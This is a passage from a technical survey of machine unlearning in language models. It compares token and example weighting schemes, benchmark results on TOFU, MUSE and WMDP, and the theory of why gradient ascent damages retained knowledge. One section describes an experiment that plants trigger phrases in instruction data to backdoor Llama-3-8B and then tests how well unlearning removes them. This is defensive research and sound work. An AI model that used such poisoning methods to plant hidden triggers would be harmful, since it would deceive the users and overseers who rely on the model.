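The SimNPO row again leaves out the division by the answer's length. NPO has almost stopped updating the model, although the model still remembers nearly the whole answer. SimNPO is still updating it, but pushes about a hundred times harder on the forgotten token than on any remembered one. Only WGA concentrates its updates on the tokens the model still remembers. *BalDRO* (2026) describes a similar problem between examples, where GA over-forgets some and under-forgets others because it has no rule for stopping on an individual example.

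Yang and colleagues tested four levels of weighting. They gave each token its own weight, averaged the weights within groups of tokens with similar weights, used one weight per answer, or used one weight for the whole batch. These are the results on Llama-2-7B with a power of 0.7 and a retain term:

| Weight applied to | 5% task: retained | Forgotten | 10% task: retained | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
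| Each token | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Groups of tokens | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Each answer | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Whole batch | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

In the 5% task, token weights did better on both measures. In the 10% task, answer weights preserved more of what the model should retain but also left noticeably more of the forget set intact, as expected, since they stop early on partly remembered answers. Token weights are therefore the better choice for thorough erasure, but they aren't better in every setting.

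These weights depend on how far each token's probability has fallen, which need not be related to how informative the token is. Wang and colleagues looked at the weights that token-wise NPO assigned during training. In an answer about an author who had won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", it gave small weights to pieces of the prize's name and a fairly large one to "his". The advantage of these weights therefore does not come from finding the meaningful words.

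### Smooth weights or hard selection

Yang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each answer by probability and trained on only a fixed share of them, each with a weight of 1. Choosing the most probable tokens is like using a shrinking weight, but with a cutoff instead of a gradual decrease, because it leaves out the tokens the model has forgotten most.

The result depended heavily on the share of tokens used for training. In the 5% task on Llama-2-7B, with a retain term, training on the most probable 90% of tokens erased the forget set but left extraction strength on the retained data at only 0.49. Training on 70% left retained extraction strength at 0.69, but extraction strength on the forget set was still 0.41, about half its original value. With 60%, the forget set stayed at 0.69. No share matched the smooth weight $p$, which erased the forget set and left retained extraction strength at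 0.66.

The ranking compares tokens only with others in the same answer, so it always selects the most probable 90%, even when the model has forgotten every token. GA then keeps lowering the probabilities of those tokens at full strength. A smooth weight avoids this flaw.

The training curves fit this explanation. With hard selection of the most probable tokens, Yang and colleagues saw three stages. The model first forgot the target answers quickly. It then recovered some of the knowledge it was meant to retain, while forgetting held steady. In the last stage, the loss on the forget set kept growing, which mostly damaged utility. They recommend stopping in the middle stage, which they could recognise from sharp changes in the gradient. The user has to stop training by hand because hard selection has no stopping rule of its own.

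### Without a retain term

The case for these weights looks much weaker without a retain term, the part of the loss that protects other knowledge. Yang and colleagues repeated their TOFU comparison without one. In the 5% task on Llama-2-7B, GA, WGA and SatImp all had utility below 0.001, while NPO kept 0.39 and SimNPO 0.31. On the MUSE news and book collections, GA, WGA and SatImp ended with no measurable retained knowledge. NPO scored 40 out of 100 for retained knowledge on the news and 62 on the books, though it forgot much less.

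The WMDP benchmark provides the clearest counter-evidence. Yang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B for 125 steps with each method, then measured its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guessing gives about 0.25 on both. They ran the experiment with and without a retain term, using their settings from TOFU.

| Method | No retain term: biology | MMLU | With retain term: biology | MMLU |
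|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.646 | 0.585 | 0.646 | 0.585 |
| GA | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| NPO | 0.526 | 0.561 | 0.265 | 0.443 |
| SimNPO | 0.352 | 0.342 | 0.262 | 0.445 |
| WGA | 0.247 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.481 |
| SatImp | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.260 | 0.539 |
| RMU | 0.248 | 0.319 | 0.349 | 0.552 |

Without a retain term, WGA and SatImp removed the biology knowledge but also most of the model's general knowledge. NPO preserved general knowledge but removed little of the targeted knowledge, and the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 0.392 to 0.462.

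NPO probably has a mild effect because it weights whole answers. If the log-probability of each token in a 500-token passage falls by only 0.1, the total fall is 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, that reduces NPO's weight to about 0.01, even though each token has lost only a tenth of its probability. NPO doesn't break down without a retain term largely because it stops before the model has forgotten much.

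WGA and SatImp stop only after they have lowered the probabilities of individual tokens, and they can do a great deal of damage before then. Their weights shrink the gradient from forgotten tokens but don't limit what else changes while the remaining tokens' probabilities fall. The optimiser may add to the damage, because under Adam, SatImp's tiny gradients still produce steps of normal length when no other loss is present. With a retain term, the retain gradient dominates as the forget gradient shrinks, and the weights work as intended.

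RMU's unusually low MMLU score of 0.319 comes from a test without a retain term, so it is weak evidence of how RMU performs as people normally use it. As Wang and colleagues describe, RMU's designers paired a term that scrambles the forget text's representation with one that preserves the representation of other text, so the test left out half of the method. With a retain term, RMU had the highest MMLU score in Yang and colleagues' own comparison, although it also forgot the least. *BLADE* reports mild damage from RMU on TOFU as well, with a utility of 0.55 in the 5% task compared with 0.60 for the retrained reference.

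Among the runs with a retain term, SatImp did best, losing only 0.05 on MMLU while bringing the biology score close to guessing. WGA lost about 0.10 and GA 0.16. But adding a retain term lowered NPO's MMLU score from 0.561 to 0.443 and made it forget far more, the opposite of what a retain term should do. Some other setting may have differed between the runs with and without a retain term, so comparisons between the two sets are less reliable than comparisons within each.

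### Later benchmarks

*BLADE* supplies a newer comparison by a different group, using the OpenUnlearning toolkit that Dorna and colleagues released so that researchers could run methods and measures in one framework. These are averages over five random seeds for the 5% TOFU task on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Model utility | Probability of forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.60 | 0.13 |
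| GA | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| SimNPO | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| *BLADE* | 0.60 | 0.02 |

NPO kept no more utility than gradient difference and forgot less. SimNPO kept all its utility because it barely forgot anything. On the MUSE books, however, SimNPO was among the strongest of the older methods. It scored 0.60 on retained knowledge, against 0.69 for the retrained reference, and almost eliminated verbatim recall. The same setting can evidently be too weak for one benchmark and suitable for another.

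The clamped entropy loss does well here, but *BLADE* also trains only small add-on matrices, repairs the retained knowledge before each forgetting step, and raises the weight of the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds a limit. In an ablation on the MUSE books with one random seed, this limit protected retained knowledge more than the clamp did. Removing the clamp, so that the loss kept pushing towards maximum entropy, lowered retained knowledge from 0.66 to 0.60. Removing the limit lowered it to 0.09, even though the forget loss was still bounded and had a gradient of exactly zero past its threshold.

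The same ablation tested other forget losses in the full system. With GA, retained knowledge fell to 0.06. With NPO it stayed at 0.66, but the model could still reproduce almost all of the text it was supposed to forget. Only clamped entropy worked in this system, but the test did not include WGA or SatImp, whose bounded losses might also have worked.

WGA, SatImp, NPO and SimNPO all remained standard baselines in *UnlearningSoup* (2026), so researchers still treat the choice among them as open. Small differences in their benchmark scores are weak evidence that one is better. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made simple, harmless changes to several popular unlearning benchmarks and found cases where supposedly forgotten information was still accessible, or where retained knowledge had degraded much more than the original scores indicated. They also warn that methods can overfit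 to a benchmark's particular questions. The large gap between shrinking and growing weights on TOFU is unlikely to be an artifact of the benchmark, but the ranking of WGA against SatImp could easily be one.

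## Weights set by an example's effect on retained data

A weight based on probability, such as the one in weighted gradient ascent (WGA), depends on how far the model has forgotten a token, not on how much the forgetting harms everything else. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 get the same weight even if suppressing one would damage the model's grammar and suppressing the other would do no harm. Huber's estimator has the same limitation in regression. It discounts large residuals but not leverage, while weights like those of Mallows and Schweppe discount both. The counterpart in unlearning would be a weight that falls as a forget example's effect on retained data grows. Several methods estimate this effect or something related to it, but some give influential examples smaller weights and others give them larger ones.

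### The G-effect

Wang and colleagues measure the harm of an unlearning step with the gradient effect, or *G-effect*. If $L_u$ is the unlearning loss and $R$ is a loss that measures the model's performance on some data, the G-effect is the dot product of their gradients:

$$e = \nabla R(\theta)^\top\,\nabla L_u(\theta), \qquad R(\theta - \eta\nabla L_u) \approx R(\theta) - \eta\, e$$

A negative G-effect on a dataset means that a small gradient step makes the model worse on that data. Wang and colleagues use cross-entropy for $R$ and compute the G-effect on the forget and retain sets. It should be strongly negative on the forget set and zero or positive on the retain set.

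Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training, so to first order a GA step harms performance on the retained data as much as an ordinary training step on the forget set would have improved it. In a run on the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, the two G-effects fell together, and the harm to retained data was about as large as the forgetting, or larger. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. The values then moved back towards zero, which means later steps did less additional damage, not that the model recovered. The effect was strongest in the first third of the layers, where Wang and colleagues think general knowledge is stored. With WGA, the harm to retained data was much smaller than the forgetting.

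These values describe plain gradient steps, but Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the gradient's overall scale. Comparing the two G-effects at the same step is therefore safer than comparing their sizes at different steps. The G-effect also leaves out curvature, a drawback Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An influence function includes it by putting the inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. Curvature matters for where training ends up, but much less for the next small step.

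Wang and colleagues also computed each answer's G-effect at steps 5, 10 and 15 of Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) and grouped the answers by their NPO weights. NPO gave the larger weights mostly to answers that had almost no effect on retained data but also contributed little to forgetting. It gave small weights to some answers that the model could have forgotten with almost no harm to retained data. Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 often went to answers that did a lot of harm.

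NPO's formula doesn't use retained data, so the pattern probably follows from the probabilities alone. An answer the model still knows has a weight near 1, but if its tokens each have a probability of 0.99, GA's push on each is only 0.01 and the answer has little effect on anything. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight falls to 0.5 when the answer's probability has dropped to a ninth of its original value. Spread evenly over 40 tokens, that drop lowers each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.94 and raises the push from 0.01 to 0.06. Even halved by the weight, the push is about three times what it was at the start.

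The G-effect could also set the weights directly. If $e_i$ is the G-effect of forget example $i$ on the retain set, the weight

$$w_i = \min\left(1,\; \frac{k}{|e_i|}\right)$$

would limit each example's contribution to the change in retain loss to $\eta k/n$ per step, to first order, for a forget set of $n$ examples. But a regression can afford to ignore a suspicious point, whereas unlearning has to remove every example in the request. An example with a weight of 0.1 needs about ten times as many steps to forget, and if its gradient stays the same, the total harm does too. Discounting it helps only if the retain term can repair the damage between steps, or if forgetting other examples also removes this one.

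### Weighting examples by their estimated influence

The method closest to a Mallows weight is *GUARD* (2025). It uses a proxy to estimate each forget example's influence on retention, $a_i$, and weights the example in proportion to $e^{-a_i/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls. *GUARD* shows that if the proxy, suitably scaled, is never wrong by more than $R$, every weight is within a factor of $e^{2R/\tau}$ of the intended one. An error of half the temperature can change a weight by a factor of 2.7, and an error equal to the temperature by a factor of 7.4.

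Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, combine influence on retained data with influence on the forget set. They use a fast estimator to calculate how much each example affects every other example in both sets. In its basic form, a forget example's score is

$$S_i = (\text{mean influence on the forget set}) - (\text{mean influence on the retain set})$$

The program subtracts the median score, divides by a robust measure of spread and by a temperature of 0.7, and takes the exponential. It limits the result to between 0.2 and 3 and rescales the weights to average 1. It weights retain examples in a similar way. The model then trains on the weighted sum of GA and an ordinary retain loss, with the example weights fixed during training.

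This procedure uses tools from robust statistics, but it doesn't bound an example's influence. Before rescaling, every weight is at least 0.2, a minimum that Mallows weights don't have. An example with a hundred times the usual effect on retained data therefore still has at least 20 times the usual influence. The limits also take effect early, since a score only 0.8 spreads above the median reaches the upper limit.

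To test the method, Zhao and colleagues planted trigger phrases in about 10% of an instruction data set and gave those examples off-topic answers in the style of science fiction. They trained Llama-3-8B on this data, then tried to remove the behaviour using about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones. The table shows how often a trigger still produced the bad behaviour. The last column gives perplexity on clean answers, which is lower when the model predicts them better.

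| Model | Triggers from training | New variants | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 0.844 | 0.462 | 50.5 |
| GA with a retain term, no weights | 0.253 | 0.132 | 45.3 |
| Weights from influence within each set | 0.163 | 0.109 | 44.9 |
| Weights from influence within and between sets | 0.153 | 0.096 | 44.6 |
| Retrained on clean data | 0.050 | 0.045 | 30.6 |

On the triggers from training, nearly all the improvement came from weights that used no information about how forget examples affect retained ones. Adding that information lowered the rate by another 0.01, which is about the variation between random seeds. The score in this experiment also had extra terms that subtracted influence computed on the answer tokens alone, so it is hard to say which component helped most.

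A second experiment also supports considering the effect on retained data. When Zhao and colleagues chose clean examples that closely resembled the forget set, perplexity rose from 45.2 to 48.5 under unweighted GA, but only from 44.4 to 45.1 with the full set of weights. They did not report the same test for weights based on influence within each set.

The weights added little computing time. On a larger data set, the whole procedure took 0.13 hours, compared with 0.09 for GA and 10 for retraining. But it lowered the success of known triggers by only 29 percentage points, compared with 97 for retraining. The number of influence estimates grows with the square of the number of examples, so the method suits small forget and retain sets. On the 5% TOFU task, the method reached a forget quality of 0.53 and a utility of 0.52, compared with 0.13 and 0.37 for GA. A variant of *BalDRO*, which concentrates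 on the examples that are hardest to forget, came within 0.01 of these scores on both measures.

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, raise the weight of influential examples, where a robust estimator would lower it. Their method uses no retain data. It estimates how much the loss on the whole forget set would rise if the model had never trained on example $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_f^{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)^\top H_f^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i^{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)$$

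Here $N$ is the number of training examples, the losses are ordinary cross-entropy, and $H_f$ is the forget set's curvature. The program calculates all of this for the last layer only. It drops examples with negative scores and weights the rest based on a smoothed version of the score, such as its square root.

Robust statisticians distrust an influential observation because it may be an error that distorts the estimate. The reversal makes sense here because the score measures influence on the forget set, which the user wants to remove, so the examples with the most influence are the natural place to start. But the score does not measure harm to retained data, and an example that strongly supports the forget set may also support related retained knowledge.

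Fan and colleagues tested the removal of one of the ten classes in the image data set CIFAR-10. IMU, NPO and GA all reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to below 0.5%, but accuracy on the retained images was 98.9% with IMU, 91.6% with NPO and 75.9% with GA. IMU took about twice as long as GA.

Much of that success came from updating only the last layer. When Fan and colleagues let IMU train all the layers, accuracy on the retained images was 63.5%, lower than GA's in the main comparison. The influence weights did help when other settings were the same, giving a retained accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 94.4% for weights based on each example's loss and 91.7% for weights based on the length of its gradient. A whole class is also easy to erase because its images are largely redundant, and ascent on the most influential 5% of them was enough. When the forget set was a random 10% of all images,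 accuracy on it stayed at 98.6%, compared with 94.3% for a retrained model.

On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-3B, IMU kept a utility of 0.33, between NPO's 0.28 and SimNPO's 0.35, while GA's fell to zero. Extraction strength on the forget set was about the same for all four. By default, IMU sets the weights once, so each example exerts a constant multiple of its persistent push under GA. Fan and colleagues' upper bound on how far the parameters travel in logistic regression grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for GA.

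### Weighting tokens by their relevance

An answer such as "her father was an optometrist" contains one word that a stranger could not have supplied. If the loss acted on that word alone, the model could keep its grammar. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, look for such words with entropy, which is low where the next word is nearly certain and high where many would fit. In an answer of $n$ tokens, token $i$ gets the weight

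$$w_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. If three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, their weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.5.

The weights always add up to $n$, so this method redistributes GA's push without reducing it. If all three entropies fell tenfold, the weights would not change. Once every token in the answer is very unlikely, the total push is close to $n$, as under plain GA.

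Entropy identifies important words better than probability does. Koh and colleagues compared several weights with human labels of important words in TOFU, and entropy scored at least 0.06 higher than every alternative on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WGA's weights did no better than chance. They are larger for tokens that the model predicts confidently, and many of those tokens are function words or repeat the question.

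In the 10% TOFU task on Llama-3.2-1B, only entropy weights and NPO passed the forget-quality test, with p-values of about 0.32 and 0.09. Entropy weights reduced the model's utility by 3.5% and NPO reduced it by 6.6%. On the older Llama-2-7B, NPO passed but entropy weights did not. Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings by multiplying its scores on forget quality and utility, which requires the retrained reference. Choosing settings this way may be why even plain GA lost only 4% of its utility on the smaller model.

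*Learning What to Forget* tries to learn the token weights from the conflict between forgetting and retaining. Its method is called *Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning* (ATWU). For a set $A$ of forget tokens, it defines the *retain conflict* as

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\Big[\,R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell^{\min}\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest value the forget loss can take. A token has a small conflict if some model can suppress it fully and still do almost as well as possible on the retain set. The definition requires a forget loss with a lower limit, so it excludes the GA loss, which has none.

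Computing the conflict directly requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each token. ATWU instead trains a simple scorer that maps the model's internal representation of a token to a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty that keeps the average weight near a chosen value. Training alternates between the scorer and the model. *Learning What to Forget* proves that, if each weight can be set freely to 0 or 1 under a fixed budget, the best joint solution selects only tokens specific to the forget set. The proof assumes that the model can suppress all of those tokens together with little harm to retained data, and that suppressing any other token does clearly more harm.

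The retain loss affects the scorer only indirectly. The model is frozen while the scorer trains, so the scorer learns to give higher scores to tokens whose forget loss is already low. Common words tend to stay probable because the retain term keeps restoring them, so their scores fall. On TOFU, the learned scores reached 0.75 on the scale from chance to perfect, compared with 0.67 to 0.68 for entropy and 0.33 for WGA's weights.

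### Good token scores with a persistent push

Knowing exactly which words are important does not make up for a bad forget loss. *Learning What to Forget* tested combinations of token weights and losses on the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B. A language model judged the answers, including answers to reworded questions. "Forgotten" is the percentage fall in the judge's score on the forget set, "Lost" is the percentage fall on the retain set, and the last column is the difference between them.

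| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgotten | Lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | GA | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| True labels | Redescending push | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Learned scores | GA | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Learned scores | Redescending push | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Learned scores, also used in the exponent | Redescending push | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| None (WGA) | Redescending push | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |

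With GA's loss, true labels scored slightly below WGA, which does not identify the important words and reached about 41. With a loss whose push fades, the same labels scored more than twice as high. The best result therefore requires both the labels and the loss.

GA left about half of the knowledge in place here and did not make the model collapse. This is probably because *Learning What to Forget* tuned each method for the best balance between forgetting and retaining, and because GA keeps pushing, the best balance comes from applying only a little of it. Four other methods that combined plain GA with a way of choosing tokens scored between 27 and 40, including entropy weights at 39.4. All four did worse overall than WGA, despite having better token scores.

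This ranking contradicts Koh and colleagues, who found that entropy weights clearly beat WGA on the same task with a model of the same size. The two studies judge success differently. Koh and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference, and entropy weights matched it closely, with an average probability for the important words of 0.415 in both models. *Learning What to Forget* rewards erasure, and a word with that much probability will often still appear in the answer.

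On the 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B, ATWU scored 91.7, ahead of SatImp at 75.6, WGA at 62.1 and NPO at 43.0. RMU, which uses no token weights, scored 85.9 after careful tuning. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap between ATWU and RMU is uncertain.

### The accuracy of influence estimates

Earlier tests found that influence estimates in deep networks poorly predict the results of retraining. But a weight only has to rank examples roughly by how the trained model would respond to slightly upweighting each one, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets influence estimates for language models in this way. Zhao and colleagues tried replacing their influence scores with random scores and with scores based on loss or gradients. All of these did worse, so the estimates contain some useful information.

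Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between influence computed on the last layer and on the whole network. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it compares the two estimates with each other and not with retraining. Test accuracy was 92.3% with the last-layer version and 89.1% with the whole-network version. Nearly identical rankings should not produce a three-point gap, so the sizes of the scores or some other difference between the runs must matter too.

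Which layers to use when estimating influence in language models is an open question. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) describes earlier findings on influence functions in these models as mixed and argues that choosing better layers could make the estimates considerably more faithful. Randomness in training is another source of error. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) treat influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness, and used it to find poisoned examples in the instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B.

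Influence estimates also go out of date as the model changes. Shankar and colleagues warn that an influence score in a large language model may describe the loss surface only near the current parameters, and collapse moves the model far from them. Fan and colleagues found that recomputing the scores during training made no difference, but they updated only the last layer, so the features behind the scores never changed. Zhao and colleagues list fixed weights among the limitations of their method.

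Normalising gradients, a common way of stabilising the estimates, makes them less useful for limiting leverage. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* normalises them so that sentences with large gradients do not dominate the ranking. That is sensible when looking for relevant sentences, but it hides the large gradients that make a forget example dangerous. Rough rankings are probably good enough to improve the average result on honest requests, but limiting the worst case would require accurate estimates for the most extreme examples. None of these experiments tested the weights on forget sets built to cause damage.

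## Damage that bounded influence does not prevent

Weights and clipping limit how strongly a forget example changes the model, but they leave the direction of that change alone. Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and the retain set. A gradient ascent (GA) step of size $\eta$, with a weight $w$ on the forget loss, moves the parameters by $\eta w\, g_F$. To first order, the two losses change by

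$$\Delta L_F \approx \eta w\,\|g_F\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_R \approx \eta w\; g_R^\top g_F$$

The second quantity is the G-effect with its sign reversed. Both changes are proportional to $w$, so a smaller weight slows forgetting and damage by the same factor. Separate weights for each token can change how much each token's gradient contributes to a step, but not the direction of that gradient. If the forget and retain gradients point the same way, any weight above zero causes some damage.

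### Random forget sets

Overlap between the two gradients is greatest when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The retrained reference has never seen these examples, but it has seen many like them, so it should predict them about as well as any other new data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* puts a limit on the difference. For a random forget set of $|F|$ examples, the reference's accuracy on the forget set and its accuracy on the whole population satisfy

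$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{population}} - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

If the reference classifies 93% of test images correctly, it will also classify about 93% of the forgotten images correctly. With 5,000 forgotten images, the probability of a gap of three percentage points or more is at most 1 in 4,000, but with ten images the bound is almost uninformative. A method that drives accuracy on the forgotten images to zero therefore misses its target by about 93 points.

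In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for averages: the reference's expected loss on a random forget set equals its expected loss on new data. They also derive that retraining moves the parameters by approximately $\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}H_R^{-1}g_F$, where $\phi$ is the forget set's share of all the data and $H_R$ is the curvature of the retain loss. Xie and colleagues use this same correction. GA follows $g_F$ without the inverse curvature, so in general it moves the parameters in a different direction.

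That formula assumes training without a penalty on the weights. With a ridge penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the same derivation gives

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \approx \phi\,(H_R + \mu I)^{-1}(g_F - g_R)$$

so retraining follows the difference between the two gradients. For a random forget set they are nearly equal and retraining barely moves the model, while GA keeps following $g_F$.

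This argument applies to records that resemble the rest of the data. It is much weaker for TOFU. A model cannot work out an invented author's details from the other authors, so the reference gets questions about those details wrong.

### A feature that both sets share

*Ascent Fails to Forget* works out the effect of overlap in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It describes the model as logistic regression but replaces the logistic loss with the exponential loss $e^{-y\theta^\top x}$. The data fall into groups, each with its own feature. Every example in a group has $yx = 1$ on that feature, so one parameter $\theta$ determines the predictions for the whole group.

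Let $r$ be the share of the retain set that uses the feature and $f$ the share of the forget set that does. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\mu\theta = k\,e^{-\theta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = W(k/\mu), \qquad k = \begin{cases}(1-\phi)r + \phi f & \text{original model}\\ r & \text{retrained reference}\\ r - f & \text{gradient difference}\end{cases}$$

The Lambert function $W$ is defined by $W(a)\,e^{W(a)} = a$. The next table gives $\theta$ for a forget set that is 10% of the data, with $r = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.001$.

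| Share of forget set on the feature, $f$ | Original | Retrained | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.35 | 3.39 | 2.86 |
| 0.10 | 3.39 | 3.39 | 0 |
| 0.1003 | 3.39 | 3.39 | −0.49 |
| 0.20 | 3.46 | 3.39 | falls without limit |

In the first row, retraining raises $\theta$ because the feature is more common in the retain set than in the forget set. Gradient difference lowers $\theta$ from the first step, so no stopping time helps, and leaving the original model alone would be better. This happens whenever $f$ lies between $\phi r/(1+\phi)$ and $r$ (0.009 and 0.1 here). The second row is the average case for a random forget set. The forget and retain gradients cancel, the penalty pulls $\theta$ to zero, and the model loses a feature that retraining would have kept. In the last row, gradient difference is right to lower $\theta$ at first but continues past the retrained value,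 so stopping at the right moment would work.

The equation for $W$ has a real solution only if $k/\mu \ge -1/e$. Gradient difference therefore has a stationary point only if

$$\mu \ge e\,(f - r)$$

If the whole forget set uses the feature, $f = 1$ and the penalty must be at least $e(1-r)$. This agrees with the appendix of *Ascent Fails to Forget*, which finds no minimum when $|F_j|/|R_j|$ exceeds $|F|/|R| + \mu|F|/(e|R_j|)$, where $F_j$ and $R_j$ are the examples that use feature $j$. Multiplying both sides by $|R_j|/|F|$ gives $f > r + \mu/e$. (When $k$ is slightly negative there are two stationary points. The one nearer zero is the minimum, although the appendix has the two the other way round.)

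For $r = 0.1$, the smallest sufficient penalty is 2.45. With that penalty, the original model would have $\theta = 0.07$ and would be barely more accurate than chance. The paper's image classifiers used a weight decay of 0.0005, almost 5,000 times smaller.

The missing stationary point depends on the exponential loss, whose gradient grows without limit as $\theta$ falls. With the logistic loss, GA's push is at most 1, so the penalty always balances it at some $\theta$. But for $f = 1$, $r = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.0005$, the balance point is near $\theta = -1{,}800$, so bounding the push makes little practical difference. The result about the wrong direction holds for both losses because the solution rises with $k$ in both.

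A weight that shrinks with the probability does better, but it cannot tell that the model should have kept the feature. Suppose the loss is logistic and each forget example has a weight of $p^\alpha$. If the penalty is negligible, the forces on $\theta$ balance when

$$r(1-p) = f\,p^\alpha(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = (r/f)^{1/\alpha} \quad\text{for } f > r$$

The next table shows the final probability of the correct label for the examples that use the feature, with the penalty included and $\mu = 0.001$ and $r = 0.1$ as before. This probability is the same for forgotten and retained examples.

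| Method | $f = 0.1$ (typical random set) | $f = 1$ (whole forget set) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 97% | 97% |
| Gradient difference | 50% | 0% |
| Weight $p$ | 86% | 10% |
| Weight $p^5$ | 92% | 63% |

The weights bound every example's influence, but in the worst case they still leave a retained label at 10%, compared with 97% after retraining. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the damage only because the model forgets less.

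Real features overlap partially. *Ascent Fails to Forget* also studies retained examples with inputs $(1, \epsilon)$ and forgotten ones with inputs $(\epsilon, 1)$. This case has no exact solution, so the paper bounds the solutions and finds a range of $\epsilon$ in which gradient difference again ends up on the wrong side of the original model. The range is usually wide and grows with the forget set.

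Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage. In another example from the same paper, a two-parameter classifier has 14 training points in four clusters, and its best boundary classifies 13 of them correctly. When two of the four points in one cluster must be forgotten, retraining keeps this boundary, which is right for 11 of the remaining 12 points. Under gradient difference, the two forgotten points exactly cancel the two retained points at the same location. The loss then favours a boundary that ignores the cluster and gets only 10 of the 12 right. That boundary is also a local minimum of the retain loss, so ordinary training from there does not change it.

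### Tests on image classifiers

The experiments in *Ascent Fails to Forget* used ResNet-9 classifiers trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three sets were random. The other six contained images that lie far along the first or second principal component of a matrix that estimates how each training image affects the prediction on every other image. The images in each of these six sets have strong, related effects on the model.

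The experiments scored unlearned models by how closely they matched retrained ones. For each image, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of classification margins over 100 unlearned models and over 100 retrained models, so zero is a perfect match. Each run's result is the 95th percentile of these scores over the images in a set. The experiments covered 35 settings of GA and 48 of a version that alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set.

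Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. Some GA runs succeeded on ten random images, but only with a learning rate and stopping time that nobody could have chosen without first seeing the retrained models. On larger random sets, GA sometimes moved the model closer to the reference on the forgotten images but made it worse on the rest. For influential images from the first component, no run showed any sign of unlearning. The alternating method had some success with images from the second component, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation needed to retrain.

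These results fit the theory but don't show that overlap is the cause, because influential images may also have larger gradients. *Ascent Fails to Forget* leaves open which correlations do the most harm and proposes measuring the influence between the two sets. It also warns against testing on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. So many MNIST images are near-duplicates that the original and retrained models hardly differ, and a method can appear to succeed by doing almost nothing.

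Wu and colleagues tested whether an estimate of the right direction would be enough for unlearning. They adapted a method that alters training images along directions calculated from influence functions, and used it to delete random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18. The public code had two errors. It computed the directions on cropped and normalised images but applied them to the raw ones, and its changes to the labels were so small that rounding erased them. After Wu and colleagues corrected the image directions, the method still failed to delete the data properly in all three runs. It either had too little effect or did substantial damage, and its models were further from the retrained ones than those of two existing methods. A direction that is right for a small step can evidently be a poor guide to the result of retraining.

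### The squeezing effect

A GA step can also do harm without any overlap in the data, because softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to one. When one token's probability falls, the combined probability of the others must rise, and they do not share the gain equally. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the resulting pattern the *squeezing effect*.

Suppose a GA step acts directly on the logits to suppress token $y$. It lowers $z_y$ by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raises every other logit $z_v$ by $\eta p_v$, so the likeliest alternative gets the largest boost. After normalisation, the log-probability of another token changes by

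$$\Delta\log p_v \approx \eta\Big[p_v + p_y(1-p_y) - \sum_{u\ne y} p_u^2\Big]$$

The most probable alternative to $y$ always gains probability. Whether the other alternatives also gain depends on how likely $y$ still is. The table shows the changes in probability per unit of step size for a vocabulary of four tokens, before and after training has made $y$ improbable.

| Token | $p$ (early) | Change | $p$ (late) | Change |
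|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten token $y$ | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.001 | −0.0015 |
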